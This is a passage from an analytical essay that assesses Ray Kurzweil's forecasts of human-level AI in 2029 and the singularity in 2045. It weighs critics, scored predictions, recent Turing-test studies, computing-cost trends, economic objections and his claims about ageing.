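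Allen and Greaves answered the first with what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories, so each further step gets harder. Breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, unlike new generations of chips. Duplication has the same problem, they argued, because a scan is of little use without knowledge of how the parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how it flies. They expected the brake to apply to building from scratch too, and saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their conclusion that nobody can write the software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

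About a week later, Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Allen and Greaves had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil pointed out that he had written *The Singularity Is Near* to answer such criticisms, including that the brain is too complicated and that software is "stuck in the mud". His complaint was fair but didn't settle much. AI Impacts observes that the real disagreement was over how quickly people gain the understanding needed to write the software. Kurzweil believed that this understanding grows exponentially, while Allen believed that complexity slows it down. AI Impacts also faulted Allen and Greaves for giving no measure of progress, without which "slow" might mean 2040 or 2140.

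Measurements of progress in brain science now support Kurzweil on instruments and Allen on understanding. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500, for the *C. elegans* connectome published in 1986, to $100 in recent projects. It has halved roughly every five years, which is exponential but far slower than progress in computing. Researchers can also record about a hundred times as much data from living neurons at once as they could in 2008. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues consider inferring what a circuit does from its structure an unsolved problem. The fly models are a partial exception because the anatomy did help explain the behavior, but a fly's brain has about half a million times fewer neurons than a person's.

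Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI software would require a deep theory of cognition. Engineers built today's AI without one, and they still can't fully explain how their models work. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had objected within days that people can model systems they don't understand. He was right, although he had brain scanning in mind, which is not how today's AI was built. Kurzweil's schedule had a similar flaw, because he counted on brain science to supply the software for AI. Instead, AI has mostly helped brain science. It now traces the neurons in brain maps and is a large part of why the maps' cost has fallen.

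### Whether anyone is in there

Grossman also asked how anyone would know whether a computer was conscious if it passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. Better performance doesn't answer that question, because a score based on replies can't distinguish a conscious machine from an unconscious one that gives the same replies.

Language models make the problem worse because they learn from text in which people often describe their feelings. A model would therefore learn to talk convincingly about inner experience whether or not it had any. Its denials are no better evidence, since developers can train a model to deny being conscious.

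A copied brain would have offered better evidence of consciousness than a language model does. Zanichelli and colleagues, who leave consciousness out of their survey, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behavior as well as the behavior. If an emulated person complained of pain, the complaint would come from the same pattern of activity that produces it in a living brain. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on that pattern would have good reason to believe the complaint, though someone who thinks it depends on living tissue would not. A language model produces the same words by a different process, so its similarity to a person is much weaker evidence that it feels pain. Kurzweil's plan for people to move their minds into computers depends on whether the copy would be conscious, and someone deciding whether to go through with it could not learn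 that from the copy's behavior.

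## How have Kurzweil's dates fared?

The failed brain forecast was one of hundreds Kurzweil has made. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and critics began grading him after 2009 ended. Kurzweil (2010) replied with his own count in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of 147 predictions for 2009, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

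In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of the ratings from the nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance for such specific predictions. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

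Much of the gap comes from loose wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. Anyone who took the prediction to mean circuits sewn into a jacket would mark it false. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, which held when he counted music players and cameras as computers. Because the book made its predictions by decade, he accepted some that were still a few years away as "essentially correct".

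The scores also depend on how Kurzweil's text is divided into predictions. Armstrong's list had 172 items, against Kurzweil's 147. Kurzweil wrote, for instance, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true. Kurzweil gets one success out of two if the halves are counted separately, and none if they are counted as a single prediction. Splitting can also lower his score, since several statements may fail because of the same mistaken assumption. Still, if all 25 of Armstrong's extra items were false and Kurzweil's own grading of the other 147 were right, he would score 127 out of 172, or 74%. How each side interpreted the predictions must therefore matter more than how it counted them.

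His predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 statements and rated more than half outright false and about a quarter true or weakly true. They unanimously rejected five, all about virtual reality so convincing that people would use it for phone calls, medical examinations and sex. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true a year late because of the pandemic.

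A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil tended to do better on software than on hardware or biology. By 2020 computers could transcribe and translate ordinary conversation, much as he had expected, but manufacturers still made chips from silicon, not carbon nanotubes. His remaining dates show the same difference.

### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet about human-level AI with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner's chosen charity receives the proceeds. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that to pass, a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

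Kurzweil set out the rules of his bet in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A full session needs at least three trials. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

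Language models have passed much shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang, judges chose it 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they chose it 36% of the time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations, in which judges chose GPT-5 as the person 59% of the time.

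The longest games, played in Finland, lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit and expected the model to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English, but it passed. However, each judge asked only about five questions, while also answering another judge's questions. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, had earlier removed the time limit too, and only one participant mistook their model for a person, but they used GPT-4, which is much older than the model in the Finnish test.

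| Test | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapor's bet | Two hours per candidate, with three judges | Still open |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 chosen as the human 73% of the time |
| Jones and Bergen's repeat | 15 minutes | GPT-5 chosen 59% of the time |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | 17 judges right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | One participant fooled by GPT-4 |

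None of these results wins the bet. Its eight hours of interviews give a judge far more chances to catch a mistake, and the committee running it can choose expert judges. In Finland, judges did worst when they relied on writing style, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better, though the sample was small. Even so, forecasters favor Kurzweil. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a public question about this bet, 524 of them put the chance of a pass at 85%.

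The test has also become a poor measure of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models succeeded by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. A model with far more knowledge than any person can pass only if its answers don't reveal that.

### What AI can do in December 2026

In mathematics and software, the best AI systems already do things that few or no people can do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several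 independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

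A strict definition of human-level AI requires more than that. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. The objection about self-improvement is weaker than it sounds, because AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. The objection about learning is more serious, because a new employee remembers last month's mistakes and a person of ordinary ability can learn an unfamiliar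 job by doing it.

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI no longer looks extreme. When he proposed it in 1999, experts ridiculed it and expected human-level AI to take a century or more, as Orf (2026) recalls in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article. *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, said Hassabis expected it within two to three years. Co-founder Shane Legg, also at DeepMind, is more optimistic than Kurzweil. In November he gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

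The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both milestones are more demanding than matching an ordinary person, which Kurzweil predicted for 2029, so Erdil and Kurzweil could both be right.

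### Quiggin's economic objection

The economist John Quiggin doubts that better AI will transform the economy as Kurzweil expects. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to arrive by steamship. Computing had changed enormously since his great-grandfather's time, but transport had barely improved, and Quiggin thought believers in the Singularity ignored how slowly most technology was moving.

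Quiggin's main argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) concerns demand. If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same as before, and computing's share of the economy doesn't change. The share grows only if they buy more than twice as much. Quiggin says that demand has stayed close to this break-even point for decades, so the share has remained broadly constant despite a vast fall in prices. Superintelligent agents could change that, and AI would then grow until it took over the economy. Otherwise, AI might transform coding and mathematics while leaving much other work unchanged. Quiggin finds this outcome a little more plausible at present, but says no one can be sure.

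In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (2026), he also points to the lack of a boom so far, with very little productivity growth four years after the launch of ChatGPT. This is better evidence against a rapid economic transformation than against human-level AI. Companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology, and productivity figures mostly reflect the weaker systems they have already adopted.

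### Computing power and 2045

Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 depends on the price-performance of computing doubling faster and faster. In 2010 he wrote that it had followed "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth" for 110 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, studied graphics processors, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Across 470 processors released between 2006 and 2021, price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. For the processors that AI researchers typically used, it doubled about every two years.

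Kurzweil's formula put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at about a year in 2011 and ten and a half months in 2026. The measured time was at least twice as long, and hadn't shrunk below the couple of years that Grossman reported. Starting from the formula's figure for 2011, a doubling every two and a half years gives about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026, while the formula gives about 10¹⁷. At the slower pace, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2124, rather than in the mid-2040s as Kurzweil expected. Chips now do much of their AI work with less precise numbers, which makes them perhaps ten times faster, but that closes only part of the several-hundredfold gap.

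AI advanced quickly anyway because companies spent more and found better algorithms. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Spending can't rise at that rate until 2045, because the cost of a training run would grow from $1 billion today to the world's current annual output in about thirteen years.

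Algorithms have no such obvious ceiling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the computing needed for a given result halves in less than five months. That is shorter than any doubling time in Kurzweil's formula for hardware. If AI reaches the level he expects by 2045, better software will probably have made up for hardware that fell behind his curve.

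Kurzweil repeated both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and still held to them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia* (itmania.hu, 2026). His forecast for 2045 now depends less on the price of computing, though. According to Orf, Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI through nanobots, microscopic robots that would enter the brain through its capillaries. Nobody has built such robots, and implants that record individual neurons still require surgery. Cheaper chips and better language models don't solve that problem directly, although a sufficiently capable AI might help engineers solve it.

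### Living long enough

To support the idea that medicine might reverse ageing, Grossman cited a mouse study from Harvard Medical School. He wrote that researchers had given telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, to mice with age-related damage, and that the mice "got younger". In *Telomerase reactivation reverses tissue degeneration in aged telomerase-deficient mice*, Jaskelioff and colleagues (2011) bred mice that lacked working telomerase and aged early as a result, then switched the gene back on. The experiment showed that restoring a missing enzyme could repair the damage its absence had caused, but it couldn't show that extra telomerase would rejuvenate a normal mouse.

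Later experiments did help normal mice. Bernardes de Jesus and colleagues (2012), in *Telomerase gene therapy in adult and old mice delays aging and increases longevity without increasing cancer*, raised median lifespan by 24% in mice treated at one year old and by 13% in mice treated at two. Telomerase carries a risk in people because most human cancers switch it on to keep dividing. Imetelstat, the telomerase drug that American regulators approved in 2024, treats a group of blood cancers by blocking the enzyme.

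Kurzweil now expects longevity escape velocity by 2032, a date that The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) traces to a recent interview. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, explains that AI would find treatments for ageing quickly enough to offset each passing year, though accidents, violence and infections would still kill people. Most of the relevant research is still in cells, animals or early human trials, and much of it targets particular diseases of old age.

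Kurzweil has moved this date before. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected medicine to be adding more than a year of life expectancy every year by 2011, which did not happen. In 2024 he gave 2029 for diligent people, but he also told The Guardian that it would happen in the early 2030s, so 2032 may be a more exact version of that forecast rather than another delay.

Life expectancy has been rising much more slowly than Kurzweil needs. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) covers the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. In the longest-lived populations, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of about six and a half years over that period, or roughly a fifth of a year per year, and the gains were slowing. The paper concludes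 that, unless medicine can slow ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade et al., 2025) covers 23 rich countries and forecasts that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will live to 100 on average.

Both studies project from the effects of existing medicine, so they can't rule out a medical breakthrough. But a breakthrough would have to come very soon to meet Kurzweil's date. AI can search millions of molecules by computer, but researchers still have to give the promising ones to people and wait to see whether they live longer. A trial that began today would need several of the six years left until 2032 to detect a difference in deaths.
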